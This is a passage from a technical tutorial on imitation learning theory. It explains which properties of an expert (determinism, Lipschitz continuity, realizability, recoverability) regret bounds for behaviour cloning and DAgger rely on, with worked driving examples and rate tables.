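# What an expert must be like for imitation learning guarantees to hold

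## What an imitation guarantee promises and where the expert enters it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision-making system from recordings of an expert, meaning whoever or whatever already performs the task. The expert may be a human driver, a person guiding a robot arm, a planning program or another trained network. Imitation learning suits tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can specify as a numerical reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and text generation among its applications.

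Much of the theory consists of guarantees, which are theorems that bound how much worse the trained system can perform than the expert, given a certain number of recordings. Each theorem covers only certain experts. Some require that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, others that the expert's actions change only slightly when the situation changes slightly. If the expert doesn't meet a theorem's condition, its guarantee doesn't apply.

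### Learning to steer from recorded drives

Neural networks have steered cars on public roads since 1989. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues collected about 72 hours of human driving for a larger effort, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Cameras behind the windshield filmed the road while the car logged the driver's steering command as one divided by the turning radius in metres. The team then trained a network to output a steering command from the image, by minimising the mean squared difference between its output and the driver's command.

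One drive is an *episode*. At each decision the car is in some *state* (its position, heading and speed, the road and the traffic), and the driver picks an *action*, here a wheel angle. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions in an episode, so a ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second has H = 6,000. Each decision earns a *reward*, say one point if the car is still in its lane a tenth of a second later, and the *return* is the sum of these rewards over the episode. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the choice may be random. *Behaviour cloning* fits a policy to the expert's recorded actions by ordinary supervised learning.

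The *expert policy* is the rule against which theorists judge the learner, and the *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the data. The two are usually the same, but they differ when researchers want to copy only part of what the expert does. Bojarski and colleagues, for example, wanted a network that keeps its lane, so they discarded the footage of lane changes and turns. The policies also differ under noise injection, in which engineers disturb the expert's commands before the car executes them but record the intended commands. The car then visits the states that a less steady driver would reach. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, prove stronger guarantees for this practice, but they compare the learner with the noisy expert, who may perform worse than the undisturbed one.

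Supervised learning relies on testing a predictor on the same distribution that supplied its training data, as Swamy (2026) points out in *Efficient Interactive Learning*. Behaviour cloning breaks this condition because the predictor's outputs affect its later inputs. When a steering network gives a slightly wrong command, the car shifts and the next image comes from a slightly different spot on the road. After enough of these shifts, the images resemble nothing in the recordings. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that every variant of behaviour cloning shares this limitation. Bojarski and colleagues warn that a car trained on human driving alone slowly drifts off the road, so they added artificially shifted and rotated images to the training data, with steering labels that would bring the car back within two seconds.

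Two errors therefore need separate names. *On-expert error* is how far the learner's actions are from the expert's in states the expert visits, and held-out recordings are enough to measure it. *Execution error* is how much worse the learner does than the expert when it drives by itself. When small mistakes lead to unfamiliar states and execution error outgrows on-expert error, this is called *compounding error*.

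### A guarantee relative to the expert

Let J(π\*) be the expert's expected return and J(π̂) the learner's. The *regret* is the difference J(π\*) − J(π̂). A typical guarantee is an upper bound on the regret that shrinks as the number of recorded episodes, n, grows.

The guarantee doesn't require a good expert. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally, whereas Foster and colleagues prove their theorems for an arbitrary expert who is "not assumed to be optimal". The proofs don't need optimality, which affects only whether small regret relative to the expert is worth having. For example, a policy cloned from a human driver who brakes too late can have almost no regret relative to that driver while making the same mistake.

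The learner also never observes the rewards. A proof must therefore rely on the expert's recorded actions and show that choosing similar actions leads to a similar return for any reward within stated limits on its size or on how abruptly it changes.

### Why the expert cannot be arbitrary

Suppose the expert can be any function of the car's position. Divide the range of positions into 100 million cells, and toss a coin for each one to decide whether the expert steers left or right there. Each decision occurs in a randomly drawn cell, and the learner earns one point for steering as the expert would. A thousand recorded episodes of a thousand decisions each show the expert's choice in at most a million cells, one per cent of the total. In the other 99 per cent, the learner can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. Averaged over the coin tosses, its regret is at least 495 of the 1,000 points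 available in an episode. More recordings would reduce the regret, but finer cells would raise it again, and a continuous state space allows arbitrarily fine cells.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, turned the same observation into a theorem for finite state spaces. The learner has no information about the expert's policy in states absent from the data, so worst-case regret must grow in proportion to the number of states divided by the number of episodes. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can consult the expert while acting. For a continuum of states, the theorem leaves no guarantee unless the expert's behaviour in one state is related to behaviour in others.

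One such tie is gradual change. If the expert's wheel angle changes by at most one degree for every ten centimetres of lateral position, then a recording made one centimetre away fixes the angle to within a tenth of a degree. The learner may instead start from a short list of candidate policies known to include the expert's. Each recording then rules out candidates for all states, including those no one has visited.

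### Regret as a sum over the expert's states

A small on-expert error does not immediately imply a small regret. The performance difference lemma, an identity that goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), relates the two.

Let J_k be the expected return of a drive in which the expert makes the first k of H decisions and the learner makes the rest. J_H is then the expert's return and J_0 is the learner's. The regret J_H − J_0 is the sum of the differences J_h − J_{h−1} for h from 1 to H, because the intermediate terms cancel.

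Each difference compares two drives that are nearly the same. In both, the expert makes the first h − 1 decisions, so the car reaches decision h in a state typical of the expert. In both, the learner makes every decision after h. Only the action at decision h differs. Let Q_h(x, a) stand for the expected return from decision h onward if the car is in state x, takes action a, and leaves all later decisions to the learner. Then

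$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x_h\sim\pi^\star}\left[\,Q_h(x_h,a^\star_h)-Q_h(x_h,\hat a_h)\,\right],$$

where a\*_h is the expert's action in state x_h and â_h the learner's. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives an equivalent proof by recursion, adding and subtracting the value of letting one policy take a single step before the other takes over.

Suppose a drive consists of three decisions. The expert earns 3.0 points alone, 2.9 if the learner takes over for the last decision, and 2.6 if the learner takes over for the last two. The learner alone earns 2.0. The regret of 1.0 splits into 0.1 from the third decision, 0.3 from the second and 0.6 from the first. This identity is exact, and it holds in any environment where the current state and action determine the probabilities of what follows.

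This expression for the regret is useful for behaviour cloning because it averages over states the expert visits, which are the states that were recorded. The difficulty is Q_h, which describes the future with the *learner* in control, and no recording of the expert contains that future. The regret also equals a similar sum over states the learner visits, with the expert in control afterwards. This second version underlies *recoverability*, a limit on the return lost by one wrong action if the expert then takes over. However, the second version depends on the learner's accuracy in states that may be missing from the data.

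### Two bounds on the cost of a wrong action

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, derive two bounds from the identity.

If every Q_h lies between 0 and B, then a term of the sum is zero when the two actions agree and at most B when they differ. Hence

$$\text{regret}\;\le\; B\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr\left[\hat a_h\neq a^\star_h\right].$$

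If a delivery route has ten junctions, with a one per cent chance of a wrong turn at each, and the return always lies between 0 and 20 points, the regret is at most 10 × 0.01 × 20 = 2 points. When each decision can earn up to one point, the maximum return B may be as large as the horizon H, which is why many guarantees contain a second factor of H.

This bound is useless for a continuous action such as a wheel angle. Maran and colleagues consider a learner whose action differs from the expert's by the same tiny offset in every state. Its squared error can be as small as one likes, but the probability that its action differs from the expert's is still 1 at every decision. The problem is not limited to this example. Simchowitz and colleagues consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that change no faster than their input. From n noiseless samples, a learner can estimate such a function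 to within an error of about 1/n. But in the worst case it matches the exact value at a new point with probability zero, however large n is, because the samples leave a continuous range of possible values there.

With continuous actions one needs a bound that gives credit for being close. Suppose that changing the action by some distance changes Q_h by at most L times that distance, which is to say that Q_h is *Lipschitz* in the action with constant L. Then

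$$\text{regret}\;\le\; L\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat a_h-a^\star_h\rVert .$$

If L is two points per degree and the learner is off by 0.05 degrees on average, its regret over H = 6,000 decisions is at most 600 points out of a possible 6,000.

The guarantee's weakness is that L can be infinite, even in very simple systems. Maran and colleagues describe one with a single available action, where each step multiplies the distance from the origin by 1.15 until it reaches a limit, and the reward is proportional to position. Discounting multiplies the reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where γ is below 1. A small displacement grows by a factor of 1.15 per step while its weight shrinks by a factor of γ, so the sum of its effects converges only if 1.15γ is below 1. At γ = 0.75, the future value changes by at most about 7.27 points per unit of displacement, but at γ = 0.9 this rate has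 no upper bound. Choosing a different expert policy would not help, because the system allows only one action.

The standard formula gives a finite L only if γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_p measures how strongly the environment amplifies differences and L_π how strongly the policy reacts to them. Maran and colleagues call this condition very demanding and often unrealistic, which seems right because practitioners usually set γ close to 1. *Incremental stability*, which means that two runs that start slightly apart converge again, also keeps L finite, provided it holds when the learner chooses the actions.

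### What each assumption about the expert is for

Both bounds multiply an on-expert error by the harm per unit of error. Some assumptions about the expert make it *learnable*, so that finitely many recordings suffice for a small on-expert error. Others limit the *harm per unit of error*, which is B or L. The table defines five common assumptions and shows what one would have to examine to check each.

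| Assumption | Meaning | Driving example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The same state always leads to the same action | At a given spot and speed the driver always turns the wheel by three degrees | The expert alone |
| Lipschitz | The action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state | At most one degree of wheel for every ten centimetres of position | The expert alone |
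| Smooth | The second derivative has a bound, so the slope itself changes gradually | The wheel eases towards its largest angle instead of stopping there abruptly | The expert alone |
| Markovian | The action distribution depends only on the current state, which the learner also sees | The driver reacts to the visible road and ignores a passenger's directions | The expert with the environment, including its sensors |
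| Realizable | The learner's policy class contains the expert policy | The driver steers in proportion to lane offset, and the learner can represent any such rule | The expert with the learner's policy class |

"Lipschitz" can describe the expert's policy, the environment or Q_h, but only the first is a property of the expert. For an expert who acts at random, Maran and colleagues measure the change in the action distribution by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. They warn that using total variation distance instead would make the assumption far stricter. Total variation treats two nearly equal wheel angles as entirely different, so a deterministic driver whose angle varies continuously with position would fail the assumption.

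Realizability formalizes advice that textbooks give in passing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a model expressive enough to capture the expert's behaviour but not so complex that it overfits. A larger policy class is more likely to contain the expert, but the learner then needs more recordings to identify the expert within it.

Whether an expert is Markovian depends on what is recorded as much as on the person. A driver who checks the mirrors may be Markovian in a log that includes the rear view but not in one that has only the front camera. Cloning can still work when the expert is not Markovian in the log. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a graphical condition under which it matches the expert's expected reward exactly. Roughly, the variables available to the learner must block every path by which something unrecorded could influence both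 the action and the outcome.

All five assumptions bear mainly on learnability. The Lipschitz assumption also affects cost somewhat, because L_π appears in the condition above. A driver who jerks the wheel at every small deviation makes the car's later path more sensitive to such deviations, and a faithful copy of that driver does the same. Recoverability and incremental stability are chiefly what limit cost, and they depend on the environment as well as the expert, so two drivers with identical habits can differ in both if one drives on ice.

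## Theorems for finite action sets: deterministic, representable and recoverable experts

A learner that chooses among finitely many actions, such as left, straight on and right, can match the expert exactly. Error in these theorems is therefore measured by how often the learner chooses a different action from the expert. The theorems differ in how many points the learner can lose through one such disagreement, and in how many demonstrations it needs to make disagreements rare. Each decision is assumed to earn between 0 and 1 points, so an episode of H decisions earns at most H points.

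### A bound that grows with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the regret bound for a cloned policy grows quadratically with the horizon. Let ε be the probability that the learner and a deterministic expert choose different actions, averaged over the H decisions and over the states the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;H^2\varepsilon .$$

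This is the earlier bound for exact matching with B = H, since the H disagreement probabilities add up to Hε. A direct proof follows the learner until it first disagrees with the expert. The proof assumes nothing about the learner after that, so the learner could lose a point at every later decision.

One factor of H is the number of steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other is the maximum number of points the learner can lose after making one. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner makes a mistake in at most 10 per cent of drives and loses at most 100 points each time, so the bound on its expected loss is 10 points. If each mistake lost the learner only the point for that step, the expected loss would be 0.1 points.

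Ross and Bagnell also gave a three-state example in which the loss is this large, and Sokolov (2018) works through it in the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*. In driving terms, the states are a fork, a main road and a side road, and the actions are A and B. The expert takes A at the fork, which leads to the main road, and then B at every later decision. The expert would take A on the side road but never goes there. The learner takes A at the fork with probability 1 − εH and B otherwise, and it takes B on both roads.

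The learner's on-expert error is exactly ε, because it errs at only one of the H decisions, with probability εH. This average excludes its wrong choices on the side road, which the expert never enters. When the learner drives, it enters the side road with probability εH and then chooses wrongly at every decision. If each wrong choice adds 1 to the loss, the expected loss is εH × H = εH².

Mistakes can also accumulate when none of them is irreversible. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program labels a sequence of items whose correct labels are all the same, using its previous label as an input. At each item the program switches labels with probability ε, so after one switch it stays wrong until it switches again. The probability that the label is wrong after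 t items is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, which is close to tε at first. For a sequence of 100 items and ε = 0.001, the program makes about 4.7 mistakes on average, although its error rate is one in a thousand when the previous label is correct.

Both examples start with a policy that already has error ε and don't show how a learner would arrive at it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the three-state example cloning has no regret after a single demonstration, since one drive shows the right action at the fork and on the main road. The example proves that H²ε is the best possible bound in terms of ε, but it doesn't show how regret depends on the number of demonstrations.

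### Recoverability and corrections from the expert

In the three-state example, the wrong turn would lose only one point if the expert took over on the side road. The learner loses 99 more because it has never seen what the expert does there. It could do better if the expert corrected it in the states it reaches by itself.

Let Q\*_h(x, a) be the expected return from decision h onward if the car takes action a in state x and the expert makes all later decisions. Let V\*_h(x) be the same quantity if the expert also makes decision h. The *recoverability constant* μ is the smallest number such that

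$$V^\star_h(x)-Q^\star_h(x,a)\;\le\;\mu$$

for every action and every state the learner can reach. If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε̃ in the states *the learner* visits, Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mu H\tilde\varepsilon .$$

The proof uses the second version of the performance difference lemma, where each disagreement now costs at most μ.

In the worst case μ is of order H, and the bound is again quadratic. On a mountain road without a barrier, for example, even an excellent driver can't undo some wrong actions, and μ is close to H. But μ is small if the expert soon gets back to where it would have been without the wrong action. If the effect of a wrong action fades by a factor of e^(−δ) with each decision, then μ is of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), the sum of a geometric series. For δ = 0.1 this is about 10.5, however long the episode. Bagnell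 (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, similarly advises reading the horizon in the quadratic bound as the time over which a mistake can propagate, not as the number of decisions.

Keeping the learner's error small is harder in the states it visits itself than in the states the expert visits, because the learner's states depend on its policy, which depends on the training data. Ross and Bagnell proposed *forward training*, which learns one decision at a time. The learner first fits a policy for decision 1. It then executes that policy, hands over to the expert, and uses what the expert does next to fit a policy for decision 2. Each policy trains on the distribution of states it will later meet. But the method needs H separate policies, which is impractical for long episodes.

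*DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm with which Ross and colleagues avoided this. It trains a single policy in rounds:

1. Fit a policy to the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let this policy drive. In every state it visits, record the action the expert would have taken, but don't execute it.
3. Add these records to all the earlier data, fit a new policy to the whole collection, and return to step 2.

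In early rounds the expert may control part of the driving, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states.

The proof treats the rounds as a problem in *online learning*, where a learner repeatedly chooses a policy and only then observes its loss. The loss here is the policy's disagreement with the expert in the states the policy visits. Some online learning algorithms have an average loss that approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, and the refitting in step 3 is one of them under suitable conditions on the loss. Let ε_N be that best policy's average loss over N rounds. The average loss of DAgger's policies, each measured in the states it visits, is then close to ε_N. At least one of these policies has a loss no greater than the average. By the recoverability bound, its regret is at most μHε_N plus a constant, once N is of order μH up to logarithmic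 factors.

That count assumes unlimited driving in each round. With a fixed number of drives per round, the stated guarantee requires on the order of μ²H² rounds, which is 250,000 for μ = 5 and H = 100. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would lower this number, and in practice DAgger often needs far fewer rounds. Bagnell reports that in a kart-racing video game, ordinary cloning failed three to four times per lap, while DAgger almost never failed after the same number of examples from the human player.

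More demonstrations did not help the cloned policy in the game, even though its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error. Foster and colleagues prove that regret vanishes as demonstrations accumulate when the learner can represent the expert, so at least one of their assumptions must fail here. Realizability is a likely candidate, because the policy was a linear function of the image, which was good enough to keep the kart on the track but may not have been able to reproduce a human's steering. Bagnell considers realizability "generally far too strict". DAgger doesn't need full realizability, but ε_N is large if no policy in the class matches the expert across all the states that the rounds produce.

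### Counting demonstrations when there are finitely many states

Rajaraman and colleagues replaced the unknown ε with the number of demonstrations. They consider S possible states and let the expert follow a different rule at every decision, so seeing the expert's action in a state at decision 3 gives no information about its action in the same state at decision 4. Their cloned policy copies the recorded action if there is one for that state and decision, and otherwise it may take any action.

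If the expert is deterministic, such a learner errs only in states missing from its recordings. A state that the expert visits with probability p at a given decision is missing from all N episodes with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected error. This product is small both for common states, which are rarely missing, and for very rare ones, which are rarely visited. It is largest at p = 1/(N + 1) and never exceeds 4/(9N). Summing over the S states, ε is at most 4S/(9N) on average, and Ross and Bagnell's theorem gives a regret of order SH²/N. With 50 states, 100 decisions and 10,000 demonstrations, ε is at most about 0.22 per cent and the regret at most about 22 points.

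No learner can do better in general, except by a constant factor. In the environment that proves this, the expert's action always earns a reward of 1, and the next state is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. The distribution contains about S rare states, each with probability 1/(N + 1). At every decision, the learner therefore has a chance of order S/N of facing a rare state for which it has no recording, and a wrong guess there loses all reward for the rest of the episode.

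Querying the expert doesn't help in this environment. Once the learner deviates, it is in the dead end, where the expert's answers are useless. The learner gets the most information by following the expert, which yields the same data as N ordinary demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that DAgger can't improve on cloning in the worst case. This is compatible with DAgger's guarantee, because a single wrong action here loses up to H points, so μ is of order H.

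#### An expert who acts at random

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a learner who reproduces the recorded action frequencies of a random expert has an expected regret of order SH² log(N)/N, with no dependence on the number of actions. Ross and Bagnell's argument gives a weaker bound because it depends on the total variation distance between the recorded frequencies and the expert's true probabilities. Even in a single state with A actions, that distance shrinks only at a rate of √(A/N), and the bound on the regret shrinks equally slowly.

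The proof replaces the learner, which reproduces the action frequencies in the data, with a policy that always repeats the action from the first demonstration that passed through the current state. Averaged over all possible data sets, this policy earns the same return as the learner. The proof then compares it with a hypothetical policy that does the same but draws from the expert's own distribution whenever the data contain no action for the current state. Every action is then a fresh draw from the expert, so the hypothetical policy earns exactly the expert's expected return. The two policies differ only in episodes that reach an unrecorded state, which have a probability of order SH log(N)/N.

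The averaging over data sets is essential. Suppose an expert tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth one point and an action worth nothing. In 10,000 recordings, the frequency of the better action typically differs from 50% by about half a percentage point. A learner who copies that frequency does worse than the expert on some data sets and better on others, and its expected regret is zero. But on a single data set of N recordings, its regret has a considerable chance of being of order 1/√N.

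#### Known dynamics

If the learner knows how actions change the state, for instance from an accurate simulator, it can plan its way back after a mistake. Rajaraman and colleagues' Mimic-MD algorithm uses this knowledge. It splits a deterministic expert's demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that occurs in the first half. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert reaches each state and takes each action there after leaving those states covered by the first half. It then uses the dynamics to find a policy that reproduces these frequencies.

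The expert does only a fraction of order SH/N of its driving after leaving the familiar states, so errors in the estimated frequencies have little effect. The regret is of order SH^(3/2)/N, which is smaller than cloning's by a factor of √H. For 50 states, 100 decisions and 10,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants, it falls from 50 points to 5.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) prove in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that no algorithm can improve on the factor H^(3/2) in general when there are three or more states. They also find a rare case in which the expert's quality matters. With three states and a reward only for the final decision, another algorithm has regret of order 1/N, with no factor of H, if the expert is optimal for the true reward.

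A learner that knows the dynamics perfectly still needs to see what the expert does. In another environment by Rajaraman and colleagues, the car stays in its initial state for the whole episode, and only the expert's action earns points. A learner that starts in a state missing from the recordings can only guess, and it loses H points if it repeats a wrong guess H times. The regret is at least of order SH/N. Each wrong action in this environment loses just one point, so μ = 1, and the expert can use the same rule at every decision.

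### Whole trajectories as the unit of evidence

For more than a decade, the quadratic rate for cloning was the usual reason for preferring DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed that this rate conflates the length of the episode with the size of the policy class. They assume a finite class Π of candidate policies that contains the expert, and let R be the largest possible return of an episode. R equals H if every decision can earn a point, but it is 1 if the only reward is a point for parking successfully, however long the manoeuvre takes.

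Their learner chooses the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi_h\!\left(a^i_h\mid x^i_h\right).$$

This is behaviour cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, the usual loss for training a network to predict one of several classes. It makes nH separate predictions and is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation for whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate policy, so they don't affect which one has the highest likelihood.

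To measure how well the learner has reproduced the expert's trajectories, Foster and colleagues use the squared *Hellinger distance*,

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2,$$

where τ runs over all possible trajectories. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same trajectory.

A standard argument from statistics bounds this distance. Consider a candidate π whose trajectory distribution P^π lies at squared distance d from the expert's distribution P\*. The average of √(P^π/P\*) over the expert's trajectories is 1 − d/2, and for n independent demonstrations the average of the product is (1 − d/2)^n. By Markov's inequality, π fits the data at least as well as the expert does with probability at most (1 − d/2)^n, which is below e^(−nd/2). Adding up this probability over all candidates shows that, with probability at least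 1 − δ, every candidate that fits the data as well as the expert satisfies

$$D^2\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The chosen policy is one of these candidates because it fits at least as well as every policy in the class, including the expert. This step fails without realizability, the assumption that the expert is in the class. The bound contains neither the horizon nor the number of states or actions.

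### Why determinism gives a faster rate

Suppose that the expert is deterministic, and let q be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's action at least once during an episode. A trajectory with a departure is one the expert could never produce, so in the sum for D² it contributes its full probability. Hence q is at most D². In an episode without a departure, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done and loses nothing. With a departure, it loses at most R. The regret is therefore at most R·q, or

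$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where ≲ means that the formula leaves out constants and the dependence on δ.

If every candidate is also deterministic, the same result follows by elimination. A candidate that departs from the expert in one episode out of a hundred matches the expert in all 10,000 demonstrations with probability 0.99^10,000, or about 10^(−44). This probability doesn't depend on how often the candidate departs within such an episode, or when. The older analysis bounded the error per decision by log|Π|/n, then multiplied by H for the number of decisions and by H again for the loss a mistake can cause, but one of these factors of H was unnecessary. For deterministic candidates, cloning that simply minimises the number of errors also achieves the better rate, so the improvement here is in the proof, not the algorithm.

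A random expert leaves no such telltale trajectories. If the expert chooses left half the time and the learner chooses left with probability 0.5 + c, both produce the same trajectories at slightly different frequencies, and D² is only about c². With D² = 0.001, the learner's probabilities can be off by about 0.03. If the expert never chooses left, a learner who does so with probability c has a D² of about c, and the same distance allows an error of only 0.001. In general, the regret is at most R times the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions, and that is at most D itself. Taking the square root gives a regret of order

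$$R\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} .$$

Foster and colleagues refine this for experts whose randomness matters little. They define

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\!\left[\left(Q^\star_h(x_h,a_h)-V^\star_h(x_h)\right)^2\right],$$

which measures how much the expected return depends on the actions that the expert happens to draw. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}}+\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

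For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and only the fast term remains. But σ² is also zero for a driver who passes a parked car on the left or the right at random, if both are equally good. The rate slows only when the expert randomizes between better and worse actions, such as by sometimes braking too late. σ is at most of order R, which recovers the general bound.

### The horizon hidden in the policy class

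The bounds above are consistent with the SH²/N rate of Rajaraman and colleagues, which no learner can beat, because log|Π| can grow with the horizon H. Suppose a learner has M candidate rules for a single decision. If it must use one rule throughout the episode, then |Π| = M, which does not depend on H. If it may choose a separate rule for every decision, then |Π| = M^H and log|Π| = H log M. With R = H, the deterministic bound then becomes H² log(M)/n, which is also quadratic in H.

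With S states and A actions, M is A^S, and using a separate rule for each decision gives a regret of order SH² log(A)/n, which matches the result of Rajaraman and colleagues except for the factor log A. Their lower bound relies on an expert who may change the rule at every decision. If the same rule applied throughout, each demonstration would provide H chances to see a rare state instead of one, so the construction behind their bound would only yield a regret of order SH/n.

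Using one rule for all decisions is a form of *parameter sharing*. A steering network does this when it applies the same weights to every image. If such a network can represent the expert, the quadratic dependence on the horizon is no longer a reason to expect cloning to fail.

Without parameter sharing, corrections can reduce regret. If the learner trains on the expert's answers in the learner's own states, as in DAgger, each of the H rules has an error of order log(M)/n in those states. Each error adds at most μ to the regret, so the regret is of order μH log(M)/n, compared with H² log(M)/n for cloning. With parameter sharing, this advantage can disappear. In the environment where the car never leaves its initial state, corrections don't help if that state didn't come up in training, even though μ is 1. With two actions, log|Π| is proportional to S in that environment, so the lower bound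 SH/N matches the deterministic rate H log|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues likewise prove that learners that can query the expert cannot improve on this rate without further assumptions about the policy class, even in benign environments.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the lower bounds of Foster and colleagues as numbers of demonstrations. For a regret of Δ, a learner needs on the order of H/Δ demonstrations from a deterministic expert and 1/Δ² from a random one. To see why a random expert requires 1/Δ², suppose it chooses left with probability either 0.5 + c or 0.5 − c, where c is of order 1/√n. Then n demonstrations can't reliably distinguish the two cases. The learner also doesn't know which action earns the reward, so whatever it does, there is a case in which it loses at least c with considerable probability. The faster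 rate of Rajaraman and colleagues for random experts still holds because it concerns the average over data sets, in which lucky and unlucky estimates cancel.

### The rates in numbers

Suppose each episode has H = 100 decisions worth up to one point each, the policy class has log|Π| = 10 (about 22,000 policies), and there are n = 10,000 demonstrations. Ignoring constants, the old bound for a deterministic expert is H² log|Π|/n = 10 points out of a possible 100. Foster and colleagues' bound for the same expert, learner and data is H log|Π|/n = 0.1. Their bound for an arbitrary random expert is H√(log|Π|/n), or about 3.2. If no single action drawn by the random expert changes the expected return by more than one point, σ² is at most H, and the bound falls to about 0.4.

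The differences grow as the required accuracy increases. Reducing the bound to 0.1 points takes 10,000 demonstrations from a deterministic expert under the new analysis and a million under the old one. With an arbitrary random expert, it takes ten million.

These rates hold for finite action sets, because q is no longer small when actions are continuous.

In the table, K is the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for a single decision. The numbers are for K = 10, H = 100 and n = 10,000, with 50 states in the row on known dynamics.

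| Assumption | Regret bound without it | Regret bound with it | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class contains the expert | May stay above zero for any n | Shrinks to zero as n grows | – |
| The expert is deterministic (one rule for all decisions) | H√(K/n) | HK/n | 3.2 → 0.1 |
| One rule serves all decisions (deterministic expert) | H²K/n | HK/n | 10 → 0.1 |
| The expert is recoverable and answers queries (separate rules, deterministic expert) | H²K/n | μHK/n | 10 → 0.1μ |
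| The learner knows the dynamics (S states, separate rules, deterministic expert) | SH²/n | SH^(3/2)/n | 50 → 5 |

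## Theorems for continuous actions: smooth and stabilising experts

The finite-action theorems require the learner to match the expert exactly. The example from Simchowitz and colleagues showed that with continuous actions, a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action and still have no chance of matching it exactly.

The probability q of at least one departure from the expert is then 1 for any number of demonstrations, so the bound R·q for deterministic experts is R, the largest possible return. Training with the logarithmic loss does not change this. Cao and Xie (2026) point out in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that a learner that spreads its probability over a range of wheel angles gives the expert's exact angle probability zero. The two policies then never produce the same trajectory.

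For continuous actions, a guarantee must assume that errors are small instead of rare. It also requires some property of the expert, the learner or the environment that keeps those errors small.

### Lipschitz value functions

Maran and colleagues extend the Lipschitz bound on regret to policies that act at random. They weight later rewards by a discount factor γ, so that 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's action distributions in a state, and let L_Q be the Lipschitz constant of the learner's value function Q. Then

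$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{L_Q}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi^\star}\left[W\big(\hat\pi(x),\pi^\star(x)\big)\right].$$

The proof applies the performance difference lemma, in which each term is the difference between Q averaged over the expert's actions and Q averaged over the learner's. Moving probability from one action to another changes the average of Q by at most L_Q times the distance moved, and W is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. For deterministic policies, the average W is at most the root mean squared error, so the bound applies to a network trained as usual to minimise squared error in wheel angle.

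The theorem assumes nothing about the expert. The expert's smoothness matters only for making W small, and the harm per unit of error depends entirely on the learner and the environment. This dependence is also a weakness, because L_Q can be infinite even if the environment and both policies are Lipschitz. Maran and colleagues prove that no other finite constant can replace L_Q in general.

They then weaken the requirement. A function is *Hölder continuous* with exponent α, between 0 and 1, if a change of size d in the input changes the output by at most a constant times d^α. For small d, this allows much larger output changes than a Lipschitz condition does. For example, with α = 0.5, an input change of 0.0001 may change the output by up to 0.01 times the constant.

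Every Lipschitz environment with a Lipschitz policy has a Hölder continuous value function, provided the state and action spaces are bounded. To see why, let G = L_p(1 + L_π) be the factor by which a difference between two situations can grow in one step. After k steps a difference d has grown to at most G^k·d, but it also can't exceed the diameter D of the space. The smaller of these two numbers is at most (G^k·d)^α·D^(1−α). Weighted by γ^k and summed over all k, this converges if γG^α is below 1, that is, if

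$$\alpha<\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln G}.$$

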